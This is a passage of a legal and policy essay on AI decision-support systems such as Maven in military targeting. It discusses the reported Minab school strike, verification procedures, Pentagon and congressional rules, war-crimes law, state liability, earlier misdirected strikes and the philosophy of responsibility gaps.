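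The short version of the check needs a strict condition, or it will become the normal one. An officer may use it only if the target will probably move or fire before the full check can end. A building that has stood in the same place for ten years will almost never meet that condition, although people inside it may. The headquarters should also publish within the command the share of targets that go through the short version. If that share rises from 5 to 40 percent in a week when the enemy has not changed tactics, the staff is probably using the short version to save time.

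### What changed after Minab

Central Command has adopted some of this. The Yeshiva World, summarising a Bloomberg report from September 2026, says the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. The military has added more open-source intelligence on civilian activity around targets. It has also tightened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

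These changes fit the failure well. Open sources can mislead, though, since an enemy can put up a website for a school that doesn't exist. Such sources should be enough to put a target on hold until somebody has checked it, but not to decide what it is.

The public account omits how old the evidence may be, who may waive that age limit, and whether a flag blocks a strike or only appears on the screen. These details would show how strong the new rules are, and the last matters most because commanders had bypassed the earlier alerts.

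Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a building as a school and an officer takes it off Tuesday's target list, the old entry stays in the database until the entry's owner changes it, and another headquarters may use it on Wednesday. Letting the software make the correction itself would be risky, because one bad update could rewrite thousands of entries. A better rule would have Maven draft the data change request, block the target for every user while the request is open, and give the owner a deadline of perhaps 72 hours.

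Nobody has published how many outdated entries the improved Maven catches. Central Command could test Maven on 200 buildings whose present use it knows, half of which have changed use since their database entries were written, and count how many in each half Maven flags. Catching 90 of the 100 outdated entries would be a big improvement, but staff might stop looking for the other 10, much as Skitka's students missed events when the aid did not alert them. The test should therefore include the analysts as well as the software.

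### Rules for the software itself

American targeting doctrine applies no matter who or what proposes a target, so the existing controls cover targets that Maven recommends. Binding rules for the software itself are much harder to find.

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last revised in 2023. It sets requirements for testing and senior review, and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that point out potential targets to an operator, but only when this is a function of a weapon. The directive therefore covers a Patriot battery but not a separate data platform such as Maven.

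In 2026, members of Congress tried to close this gap. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the Pentagon to update its policies, including the directive, to cover AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions on the use of force. The new policies would have to set requirements for testing, human involvement, auditability and rapid revalidation, among other things. They would cover both target development and the choice of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. In that article, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls this a "big change".

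The committee approved the bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, MeriTalk reported, and JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists section 1513 among its contents. The full House still had to pass the bill, and negotiators had to reconcile it with the Senate's version, before it could go to the president. Even as law, it would specify which subjects the Pentagon's revised directive must cover but let the Pentagon decide how strict to be, so a log that nobody reads could satisfy the "auditability" requirement.

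Legal reviews of new weapons are another way to keep a chain of responsibility. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews its own new weapons. Whether an AI-DSS needs such a review is disputed. One argument against it is that an AI-DSS, like a map or a radio, does not damage anything by itself. But a program that ranks 1,000 buildings and sends the approved ones to a launcher changes how a force fights, and the broad term "method of warfare" may cover it.

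The practical argument for a review seems strong whichever reading is right, because lawyers would ask about error rates and intended uses before lives depended on the answers. But a single review before purchase would miss most of what matters in software that changes every few weeks and draws on databases that other agencies maintain. A useful review would approve particular functions in particular conditions, and lawyers would reopen it after a large update or a move to a new country.

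The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI applied to advisory software as well as weapons. They called for AI that people can trace and can switch off if it behaves in unintended ways. From 2021, Pentagon leaders asked the services and agencies to name officials to lead work on responsible AI. In a targeting headquarters, a responsible AI officer could be quite valuable if they had the power to suspend one function, such as summaries of enemy intent, until it passes a test. An officer who can only give written advice will probably be overruled by a commander who wants to use the function immediately. The officer should also report to someone whose success doesn't depend on how many people use the system.

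Section 1501 of the House committee's bill would also set up a programme to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. What the programme covers would depend largely on how it defines an incident. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault at Minab, so a definition limited to malfunctions might exclude that strike. A better definition would include any case in which people relied on wrong AI output or did not get a warning they reasonably expected. It should also cover near misses, such as a wrong target that an analyst caught an hour before a planned strike. Near misses are more common than disasters, and people are usually more willing to talk about them.

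*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson in Foreign Policy In Focus, proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should automatically suspend an AI targeting system in comparable missions and trigger an independent review and a public explanation of the system's role. Hudson borrows the idea from software companies that stop releasing new features once a service has failed too often. The commentary also cites a Red Cross recommendation that armed forces re-test or suspend AI systems when concerns arise about their reliability, safety or legality.

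An automatic suspension rule is useful because nobody has to find the courage to stop a campaign in its first week. Some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, yet the strikes continued at a high rate. But suspending Maven alone would have been a poor remedy, because staff would have gone back to spreadsheets and slides that drew on the same outdated database, with fewer tools for checking it. A better rule would also have suspended strikes on the same type of target, meaning every building whose function had been identified from old evidence. Commanders could still have attacked launchers they could see. The rule would need to require little proof for a short pause, perhaps 48 hours, and more for a longer one, because an enemy could otherwise halt a campaign with false reports.

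### Does procedure cost lives?

A commander could object that every hour spent on checks gives the enemy another hour to fire missiles, and that the people those missiles kill matter as much as the children in a school. This is true, and procedures should account for it. Delay can also hurt civilians by prolonging a war. The software also helps. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events and those without it to about 84, despite the errors the aid caused.

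The objection is strongest for mobile targets, which the short version of the SOP is meant for. It is much weaker for buildings selected months or years before a war, because planners can do most of the checking in peacetime.

Faster strikes are also valuable only if they serve the purpose of the war. O'Connor reports that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region in November 2026, almost nine months after the war began. That makes it hard to argue that hitting another few hundred targets on the first day was worth skipping the checks, though it does not prove that a slower campaign would have gone better.

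Some procedures will turn out to be unnecessary. William Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge will be to loosen restrictions in time as the technology improves. A headquarters should be willing to do this when it has figures to support it. If independent sources have contradicted none of the last 2,000 recommendations for runways, the staff could check only a sample of runways and spend the time saved on warehouses. Clark raises an opposing concern in the same article. The older process involved many planners with different expertise who checked one another, and software that replaces them removes those checks, which nobody had to write down. Some of the new steps therefore replace old ones.

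The worry about box-ticking is harder to answer. Nurses sometimes skip or rush a second check even though it is mandatory, and the people who revalidated the school had a procedure too. A nine-step form could easily make box-ticking worse, because a complete file looks careful even if the checks were rushed, and everyone who signed it can cite it in their own defence.

This can show up in the logs. An officer who approves 60 targets in 10 minutes has not read the files, and if 300 overrides contain the same sentence, nobody is giving reasons. A headquarters can test more directly with the false files it plants for training. Suppose the step that requires an independent source has not stopped a single target in a month. If it also misses 9 out of 10 planted files with outdated entries, people are marking the step complete without doing it, and the commander has to find out whether they lack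 time, sources or interest. If it catches 9 out of 10, the real list probably had few outdated entries. If a step catches nothing that another step wouldn't catch, the headquarters should delete it so that analysts can use the time for other work.

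## Who is legally responsible when a wrong recommendation is followed?

A complete record shows which officer approved a strike and what evidence that officer had, but whether the officer broke the law depends on which body of law applies. The state will usually owe compensation if its forces failed to check a target properly. Officers may face military discipline for carelessness. Convicting an officer of a war crime is much harder, because prosecutors generally have to prove what the officer knew. No court seems to have tried anyone for following a wrong recommendation from an AI-DSS, so lawyers must reason from treaties and from older cases in which the bad information came from people.

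### One strike in three versions

Suppose the warehouse beside the rail yard now holds flour, but the software recommends striking it as a missile depot because of a ten-year-old database entry. The commander approves the strike, and 12 workers die. The versions of this case differ only in the conduct of the people involved.

- No check: The operator passes the target on after a glance. A recent picture, one click away, shows bakery vans at the loading doors. The commander assumes that the operator has looked at it.
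- Misled: The operator spends 20 minutes on the target. A new picture shows guards and covered crates, and an informant with no access to the database reports missile parts inside. The informant is wrong and the guards are there to stop theft, but nobody at the headquarters has reason to suspect this.
- Override: The software warns that the entry is out of date, and an analyst adds that civilians may be working in the building. The commander reads both warnings and approves the strike anyway, because superiors want a full list by evening.

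The table gives the most likely results for a country that has ratified both the First Additional Protocol and the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC).

| Route to responsibility | No check | Misled | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of the duty to verify | Yes | Probably not | Yes, unless the strike could not wait |
| War crime, if the law requires intent and knowledge | No | No | Only if the commander knew the building was civilian |
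| War crime, if recklessness is enough | Only if the operator saw the risk | No | Quite possibly |
| Command responsibility | Only if the operator committed a crime | No | No, the commander answers directly |
| State responsibility | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| National military discipline | Yes | No | Yes |

Lawyers agree that the software bears no responsibility in any of these cases. In 2019 the governments that discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations adopted a guiding principle that people cannot transfer accountability to machines. They wrote the principle for weapons, but it is even easier to apply to advice that a person could have rejected.

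Following an AI system's recommendation is not in itself a defence. The Rome Statute allows a soldier to plead a superior's order in narrow circumstances, but the system's recommendation is not an order. It is relevant only as evidence of what the officer believed and whether that belief was reasonable.

### The duty to check

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify targets and take other feasible precautions. This duty clearly applies to the commander who approves the attack. It arguably also applies to an operator who assembles the target file, since that is part of planning the attack, but governments have not always read the article so broadly. Until 2005, Switzerland accepted some of these obligations only for commanders of battalions or larger units.

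Many governments define "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances. An army with few surveillance aircraft doesn't break the rule by failing to watch every building for a week. But opening a picture that takes one click to see is feasible under any interpretation, so the operator who checked nothing broke the rule, and so did a commander who had no basis for assuming that someone had checked. The misled operator probably did enough. The commander who overrode the warnings could defend the decision only by showing that the strike could not wait, which is hard to show when the target is a building that has stood there for ten years.

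Article 50 of the protocol also requires attackers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat the person as one. Under Article 52, if they are unsure whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, is in military use, they must presume it is not. Neither article gives a percentage for how much doubt triggers the rule. In the earlier example, three facts that were each 90 percent likely left a 27 percent chance that the building was not a depot in use. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a 27 percent chance counts as doubt. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the rule in Article 50 applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the information.

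These presumptions protect civilians only if somebody is in doubt, and automation bias tends to remove doubt. An officer who sees a clear label with no date beside it may not question it. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, places a working primary school squarely within the presumption. This holds for anyone who knew the building might be a school. But according to published accounts, the staff who developed the target thought it was a naval building, so they had no doubt to resolve in favour of civilian status. The duty to verify is more useful here because it applies even to people who feel certain.

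Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the protocol, so only customary law applies between them, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law. The United States accepts the main duties as custom but has been more reluctant about the presumptions. In its 2015 law of war manual, the Pentagon denied that customary law contained any. In a 2023 revision, it instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This brings the American position close to Article 52, but the manual leaves room to argue about how good the information has to be, for example whether a ten-year-old database entry is enough.

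### What a reasonable commander would have done

Courts judge a commander on what he or she knew or could have known at the time. The standard goes back to the 1948 trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had ordered the destruction of homes across northern Norway because he expected Soviet troops to pursue his army. The pursuit never came and the destruction turned out to be unnecessary, but the American tribunal acquitted him on that charge because the danger had looked real when he gave the order.

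This protects commanders from being judged in hindsight but doesn't excuse ignorance they could easily have corrected. In the 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. A commander who had a recent picture and didn't look at it fails that test. As Orenstein explains, the United States treats an attack as consistent with the rule of distinction if the attacker reasonably believed in good faith that the target was lawful. On that view, the strike in the misled version breaks no rule, although it hit a civilian building.

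The reasonable commander standard is harder to apply when software changes how everybody works. In a July 2026 Opinio Juris article about Minab, international lawyers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Jessica Dorsey warn that fast, AI-supported operations could change what counts as reasonable. If every headquarters approves targets in 20 seconds, an officer who does the same looks like a reasonable commander, and civilians have less legal protection even though no treaty has changed.

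Courts in other fields have held people liable even when they followed common practice. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios then, but the judges reasoned that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. The case doesn't bind anyone in war, but its reasoning applies well to software. It would prevent a commander from defending a 20-second review on the grounds that such reviews are normal. It might also count against a commander who had a program that could compare old and new pictures of every target and never used it.

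### When a mistake becomes a war crime

Article 8 of the Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. Article 30 requires that the accused meant to do the act, knew the relevant facts, and either meant to cause any result that is part of the crime or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. A person who bombs a flour store believing it is a missile depot means to bomb the building but does not know that it is civilian.

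Article 32 covers such mistakes of fact. A mistake excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the mental element of the crime, even if the mistake was unreasonable. The operator who checked nothing therefore has a good defence to this charge, because a belief formed carelessly can still negate the mental element. Judges will be harder to persuade that the operator held the belief if it was unreasonable, but carelessness alone is not enough for the crime.

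Germany, which has written the Rome Statute's crimes into its own law, has dealt with a case much like that of a commander misled by a wrong recommendation. In September 2009, Colonel Georg Klein ordered an airstrike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz, Afghanistan. The strike killed dozens of civilians. An informant had repeatedly assured Klein's staff that only insurgents were present. Federal prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because they accepted that Klein had believed this.

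Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, which means going ahead without justification while aware of a substantial risk, is enough for a war crime. The judges in the Galić case held that "wilful" attacks on civilians include reckless ones but not merely negligent ones. ICC judges have taken a narrower view of their own statute. A 2007 decision in the Lubanga case accepted a form of recklessness, but the judges in the Bemba case rejected it in 2009, and later chambers have mostly followed them. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), a statement on Minab, counts serious violations as war crimes if people commit them deliberately or recklessly. Orenstein takes the narrower view, under which even gross negligence is not enough.

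This disagreement matters most for the commander who overrode the warnings, knowing that the evidence was old and that civilians might be inside. That is close to the standard definition of recklessness, but under Article 30 prosecutors would have to show that the commander knew the building was civilian. A commander who suspected the truth and avoided asking for a new picture so as not to find out would be in a weaker position. Many national courts treat such wilful blindness as knowledge, though it is unsettled whether the ICC would.

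Long target lists make it harder to decide what a commander knew. Suppose a commander approves 1,000 targets from old entries, knowing that about 1 percent of such entries are wrong. For any one target, the risk of hitting a civilian building is about 1 percent, far too low to count as knowing that the strike will hit one. But if the errors are independent, the chance that the list contains at least one civilian building is more than 99.99 percent. If legal knowledge were assessed for the list as a whole, the commander would count as practically certain of bombing civilians.

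Criminal law normally looks at each attack separately, and for good reason. All commanders of long campaigns can be sure that some strike will hit the wrong building, and it would be absurd to conclude that they all intended it. The expected number of errors is more relevant to the duty to check targets. A commander who expects 10 wrong targets and could identify most of them with a week of staff work must try to find them.

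### Why command responsibility fits badly

Command responsibility is a superior's liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, prosecutors must prove that forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime, that the commander knew or should have known about it, and that the commander failed to take reasonable measures to stop it or have it punished. The doctrine suits cases such as a general ignoring reports that subordinates are killing prisoners.

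Command responsibility under Article 28 sets a much lower bar than Article 30, since it covers a military commander who "should have known" of a crime, but it applies only if a subordinate committed one. If an operator approved a target without checking it and sincerely believed the depot was there, the operator was careless but committed no war crime, so the commander who allowed this isn't liable under Article 28. The software's recommendation can't count as the crime either, because software is neither a subordinate nor able to commit crimes. In the override version, the doctrine isn't needed because the commander made the decision personally.

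Orenstein also regards Article 28 as a mostly theoretical option for Minab, but describes its test too strictly, as knowledge or conscious disregard of information. The statute applies the conscious disregard standard only to civilian superiors; for military commanders, "should have known" is enough. The main obstacle to using Article 28 is still the lack of an underlying crime.

The First Additional Protocol is more flexible on this point. Article 86 refers to a subordinate's "breach" of the protocol and makes superiors liable to penal or disciplinary action, depending on the case. Failing to verify a target is a breach even when it isn't a crime. A commander who knew that operators were approving targets after a glance and let them continue could therefore face discipline.

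### The state can be liable when nobody is guilty

A state is legally responsible for what its armed forces do, including what they do against orders. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state that violates the rules must pay compensation if the case demands it. The United States has ratified the Fourth Hague Convention of 1907, which contains nearly the same obligation. The state is responsible even if nobody identifies a guilty officer or the error is spread across several people and agencies.

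The clearest precedent is a school bombing in June 1998, during Eritrea's war with Ethiopia. Eritrean aircraft attacked the airport at Mekele, but some of their cluster bombs fell on a neighbourhood around a school, killing 53 people, including 12 pupils. In 2004, the commission that settled claims from the war held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions, although it did not find that Eritrea had aimed at the school. The commission applied Article 57 of Additional Protocol I as customary law because Eritrea had not ratified the protocol.

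By that reasoning, the state is liable if its operator checked nothing or its commander overrode the warnings. Lawyers disagree about the version in which the attackers were misled. Orenstein describes distinction as an objective obligation, meaning that the target must actually be military, but notes the American exception for reasonable mistakes. If the obligation is objective, the state owes the workers' families compensation even though everybody did their job well, whereas if reasonable mistakes are an exception, it legally owes them nothing. The first answer seems fairer to the families, who could not have prevented the error, but the second is easier to reconcile with a standard that judges attackers by what they could know.

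States often cannot enforce these claims, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented in some form. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran sued the United States at the court under existing treaties. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million for the 248 Iranian dead without admitting liability. One of those treaties, the 1955 Treaty of Amity, ended after the United States withdrew from it in 2018. Iran would have trouble finding a basis for a similar case over Minab.

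### What happened after Belgrade, Kunduz and Kabul

National military law is the most likely source of punishment. Under Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, service members commit dereliction if they knew or should have known of a duty and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. If someone dies as a result, the maximum sentence is 18 months in prison for negligent dereliction and two years for wilful dereliction. Ineptitude is a defence, so an operator who was never trained to check a database entry might avoid conviction. A written procedure makes dereliction much easier to prove because it establishes the duty.

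Even so, convictions for mistakes in combat are rare. In 1994 American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The Air Force court-martialled only one person, an officer on the radar plane that was supposed to control aircraft in the area, and the jury acquitted him. In 2002 an American pilot bombed Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan, killing four. The Air Force originally charged him with manslaughter but settled for a reprimand and a fine of about $5,700.

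Commanders use administrative measures such as reprimands, removal from a post or compulsory retraining more often than criminal prosecution. These measures require less evidence than a criminal conviction, and a reprimand can end an officer's career. The public usually learns very little about these measures.

The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is the closest precedent for a strike based on a wrong database. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The United States paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the dead and injured. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal thought it inappropriate to hold the aircrew or senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them the wrong information. An approving commander who relied on an AI-DSS could make the same argument, and it would be a good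 one unless the commander had reason to doubt the information.

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz run by Médecins Sans Frontières, killing 42 people. The crew had orders to attack a building several hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized. They had taken off in a hurry without loading the no-strike list. Because the plane had moved off to avoid a missile, the coordinates pointed to an empty field, so the crew looked for a building that matched a spoken description. The aircraft's targeting system later pointed to the correct building, but the crew no longer trusted it. Staff at headquarters received the coordinates of the building the crew were about to attack and had the hospital on their no-strike list, but nobody connected the two.

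The military's investigation found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict. Sixteen people, including a general, faced administrative or disciplinary measures. One lost a command, and others received reprimands, counselling or retraining. None faced criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, said the term "war crime" is typically reserved for intentional acts. The families received condolence payments of about $6,000 for each death, which the United States does not regard as compensation for a legal wrong.

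Nobody received even a reprimand for the Kabul drone strike of August 2021. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found mistakes in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of the law of war. Video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child would have been easy to miss at the time. In December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' recommendation to punish nobody.

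The difference in treatment is easier to explain by procedure than by the number of deaths. At Kunduz, investigators identified rules that particular people had broken, while at Kabul they concluded that people had followed an inadequate process in good faith. If inquiries treat the use of an AI-DSS in the same way, an operator who skips a mandatory check will probably be reprimanded, but no one may be reprimanded when a whole headquarters approves targets too quickly under a procedure that looks lawful.

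### The legal dispute over Minab

Published legal analyses largely agree that the United States broke the rules on precautions. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch said the violation "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Orenstein finds it hard to see how the attackers had done everything feasible, because the building was fixed, the area was open to observation, and unclassified pictures showed that the site had become a school. Failing to verify the target is a separate violation from attacking a civilian building.

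Orenstein places the duty to verify on Central Command's targeting officers, its lawyers and the approving commander. But because the lawyers would have reviewed the same outdated label, Orenstein sees a systemic failure more than an individual one. The later missiles also raise a question about the duty of constant care. Launching them after learning that children had survived the first impact, or programming them in advance without any chance to reassess, would need a separate justification.

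The dispute is about whether the strike was also a crime. In March, Amnesty International (2026) said that, on certain assumptions, it "would amount to recklessly launching an indiscriminate attack", which governments would have to investigate as a war crime. In September, a UN fact-finding mission went further and found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission is made up of independent experts, and the Human Rights Council created it in 2022 to investigate abuses in Iran. According to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by The Korea Times, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile and collateral damage from a strike on the base next door.

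The mission found that the United States "acted wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness", according to passages quoted in *UN Report*, an article by Anzalone (2026) for the campaigning site Antiwar.com. The passages describe failures of verification, and the mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence". It therefore relied on the wider standard from the Galić case, and its finding does not mean that the Americans knew they were aiming at a school. Anzalone's statement that the United States "intentionally targeted" the building could easily mislead readers on this point.

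Some of the criticism comes from lawyers who do not defend the war. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) calls the attack on Iran an act of aggression and says the United States and Israel undoubtedly committed war crimes in it, but finds the UN fact-finding mission's reasoning unconvincing. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

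The finding has several weaknesses. Recklessness requires a person who was aware of a substantial risk. The best evidence of such awareness is CNN's report that senior commanders overrode notices about old entries, but no published account says that those notices singled out the school. Nor has anyone shown that the person who approved the strike knew about the analyst's 2019 note, and a court cannot convict someone by adding one person's knowledge to another person's decision. States are responsible for violations, but individuals commit war crimes and stand trial for them. The mission attributed the crime to "the United States" without identifying whose state of mind it meant.

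The term "indiscriminate" is also hard to apply. In the First Additional Protocol, it covers attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. The Americans aimed an accurate missile at a particular building, which they apparently believed to be naval. A defence lawyer would call this a mistaken attack on a civilian object, which is a crime only if the attacker knew the building was civilian. The reply is that people who have not made a real effort to find out what a building is cannot claim to have directed their attack at a military objective. Woodcock and Dorsey argue similarly that relying on information known to be outdated is arguably reckless rather than a genuine accident. This reply is attractive, but it could make any badly verified strike indiscriminate, leaving only the mental element to separate crimes from mistakes.

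Woodcock and Dorsey cite a Sky documentary in which a former DIA analyst describes repeated warnings to senior staff that target records had gone years without review, although internal rules required one every three to five years. The analyst adds that leaders considered this acceptable. If this account is true, the institution knew about the problem, which greatly strengthens the case for state responsibility. It would support prosecuting only people who knew about the problem and had a part in the attack.

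"Reasonable grounds" is a standard for opening an investigation, far below the proof that a conviction requires. The mission asked the US government for information in June and got no answer. Trumbull (2026, *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*) argues that this body of law cannot give the public the quick clarity it wants after an attack that kills civilians. That seems right, since an attack's legality depends on what people knew and considered beforehand, and most of that is in classified files.

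A trial at the ICC is very unlikely. The United States is not a member, and neither is Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post. The court might still have jurisdiction over Iranian attacks that hit Jordan and Cyprus, both members. It could hear a case over Minab only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction, which could also expose Iranian officials, or if the UN Security Council referred the case, which the United States could veto. The Trump administration has also imposed sanctions on ICC officials (O'Brien, 2026, *Six months into the US‑Iran war, will there be any accountability*). Other countries could prosecute under universal jurisdiction, which lets national courts try certain crimes committed abroad, but they would need a suspect and evidence that the Pentagon controls.

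American prosecutors have the evidence, but the federal war crimes statute is narrow. According to Orenstein, it covers murder and intentionally causing serious injury, excludes collateral damage and lawful attacks, and gives the secretaries of defence and state a say in whether to prosecute. Judging by the precedents, those involved would probably receive reprimands at most.

### How much checking does a good record excuse?

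The main unsettled question about AI decision support systems is how far an officer may rely on one to fulfil duties under the law of war when it has nearly always been right. Blanchard and Bruun list such reliance among the open legal issues.

Suppose a system's recommendations are right 99 percent of the time, and a 20-minute review catches 80 percent of its errors. Reviewing 1,000 targets takes 333 hours and prevents 8 wrong strikes, or about 42 hours per wrong strike prevented. Few lawyers would call that infeasible before a planned war. If the system is right 99.9 percent of the time, the same 333 hours prevent on average 0.8 wrong strikes, or over 400 hours per wrong strike prevented. A commander could then argue that the staff would save more civilians by using the time in other ways, such as choosing smaller weapons or planning strikes for when a neighbourhood is empty.

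Lawyers who accept this argument judge verification by its results. They think that if the software identifies depots more accurately than any analyst, a reasonable commander verifies a target by relying on it, just as pilots rely on an altimeter without measuring the height themselves. Other lawyers think people have to make the judgement themselves. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that these systems increasingly shape which targets a headquarters considers at all, and that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. On that view, the software's excellent record may reduce the time an officer spends on a target but can't replace the officer's own assessment.

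The argument from results holds only for the task and place in which the results were measured. An officer can no longer rely on it once there is a specific reason for doubt, such as an outdated entry or a colleague's objection. In the override version, a perfect record on other targets would not protect the commander, because the system had flagged this entry as out of date.

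## How should responsibility be divided when many people shaped the decision?

In the version of the warehouse strike where false information misled everyone, 12 workers die, nobody at the headquarters has done anything wrong, and the state may not owe the families compensation. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm that somebody should answer for when nobody can fairly be held responsible. Every war produces a few such cases, and the worry is that AI could make them routine.

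### The argument for a gap

The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), a paper about machines that learn. The argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for something only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. Blaming them without that control is unjust.
2. With an ordinary machine, the instructions settle who has control. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, its owner answers for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer does.
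3. A machine that learns on the job changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its owner can predict everything it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour.
4. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of the machine's actions to answer for them fairly.
5. Society depends too much on such machines to give them up, so the gap will grow.

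*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies similar reasoning to war and goes further, concluding that it is unethical to use weapons that choose their own targets. Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. An army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. Sparrow imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, and considers who could be put on trial. The programmers are not to blame if they warned buyers that the machine might attack the wrong targets, or if they could not have predicted its choice. The commander did not control that choice, and punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow therefore finds nobody who can be held responsible.

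Sparrow accepts that having a person approve each attack avoids the problem "in the short-to-medium term", but thinks a version of it returns when people rely heavily on a machine's output. His example is a fighter pilot whose display turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong and the pilot fires, it is unclear whether the pilot should be held responsible for the result. An operator who sees Maven's yellow boxes is in a similar position, though usually with more chance to check the underlying data.

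Matthias's third step fits advisory systems less well. A detection program's internal numbers normally stay fixed between updates, so it does not change its own rules during an operation. Nobody can predict which building it will mislabel next, but tests can show roughly how often it mislabels buildings in a given place. Matthias dismisses such error rates in a footnote because they cannot rule out a particular error, but this seems too quick. A doctor who prescribes a drug that harms one patient in 1,000 cannot know which patient it will harm, but is still responsible for prescribing it.

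In another footnote, which is harder to dismiss, Matthias considers having an expert check everything the machine produces, and objects that people build such machines precisely for situations where experts are not available. That is partly true of Maven, since 20 people cannot give each target the attention that 2,000 could. But somebody senior, not the software, decided how many targets the headquarters would process and how many people would check them, and that person had control in Matthias's sense. Jack Shanahan, a former director of Project Maven, worries that ambitious officers will use the time AI saves to make more decisions instead of better ones (Manson and Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*). If they do, much of what looks like a responsibility gap will actually result from decisions about pace and staffing.

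### Does a signature settle it?

The usual official answer is that the person who approved the strike is responsible for it. That answer works in the versions of the warehouse strike where the commander overrode the warnings or the operator skipped an easy check.

Placing responsibility on the officer who approves a strike works badly when that officer has 20 seconds per target and will lose the job for slowing the list. The officer can refuse on paper, but lacks the knowledge to judge the target and has little alternative to approving it. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that the person at the end of such a process may be "ornamental rather than meaningful". Bode adds that focusing on the final decision draws attention away from earlier stages such as data preparation, where the error at Minab began.

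A better answer is to hold responsible whoever put the system into use. Sparrow compares this to firing long-range artillery, where the commander knows that some shells will miss and is responsible for those that do. Sparrow thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, but an AI-DSS does not do that. If the published accounts of Lavender are right, whoever approved its wide use knew that about one in ten names in a sample was wrong, and so bears more responsibility for the resulting deaths than an officer who spent 20 seconds on a name.

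This answer holds only if someone has measured the error rate. A commander who fields software without testing it locally has not knowingly accepted its error rate, but is responsible for failing to find out what it was.

Others rely on military hierarchy. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command already provides a way to decide who answers for an autonomous weapon. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what such machines do. This would at least give the families and parliament somebody to question. But promising to take the blame cannot make a general guilty of a mistake the general had no part in, and the promise means little unless it carries a penalty, such as resignation. A general also has no authority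 over a software company, or over a separate agency that maintains the target database.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

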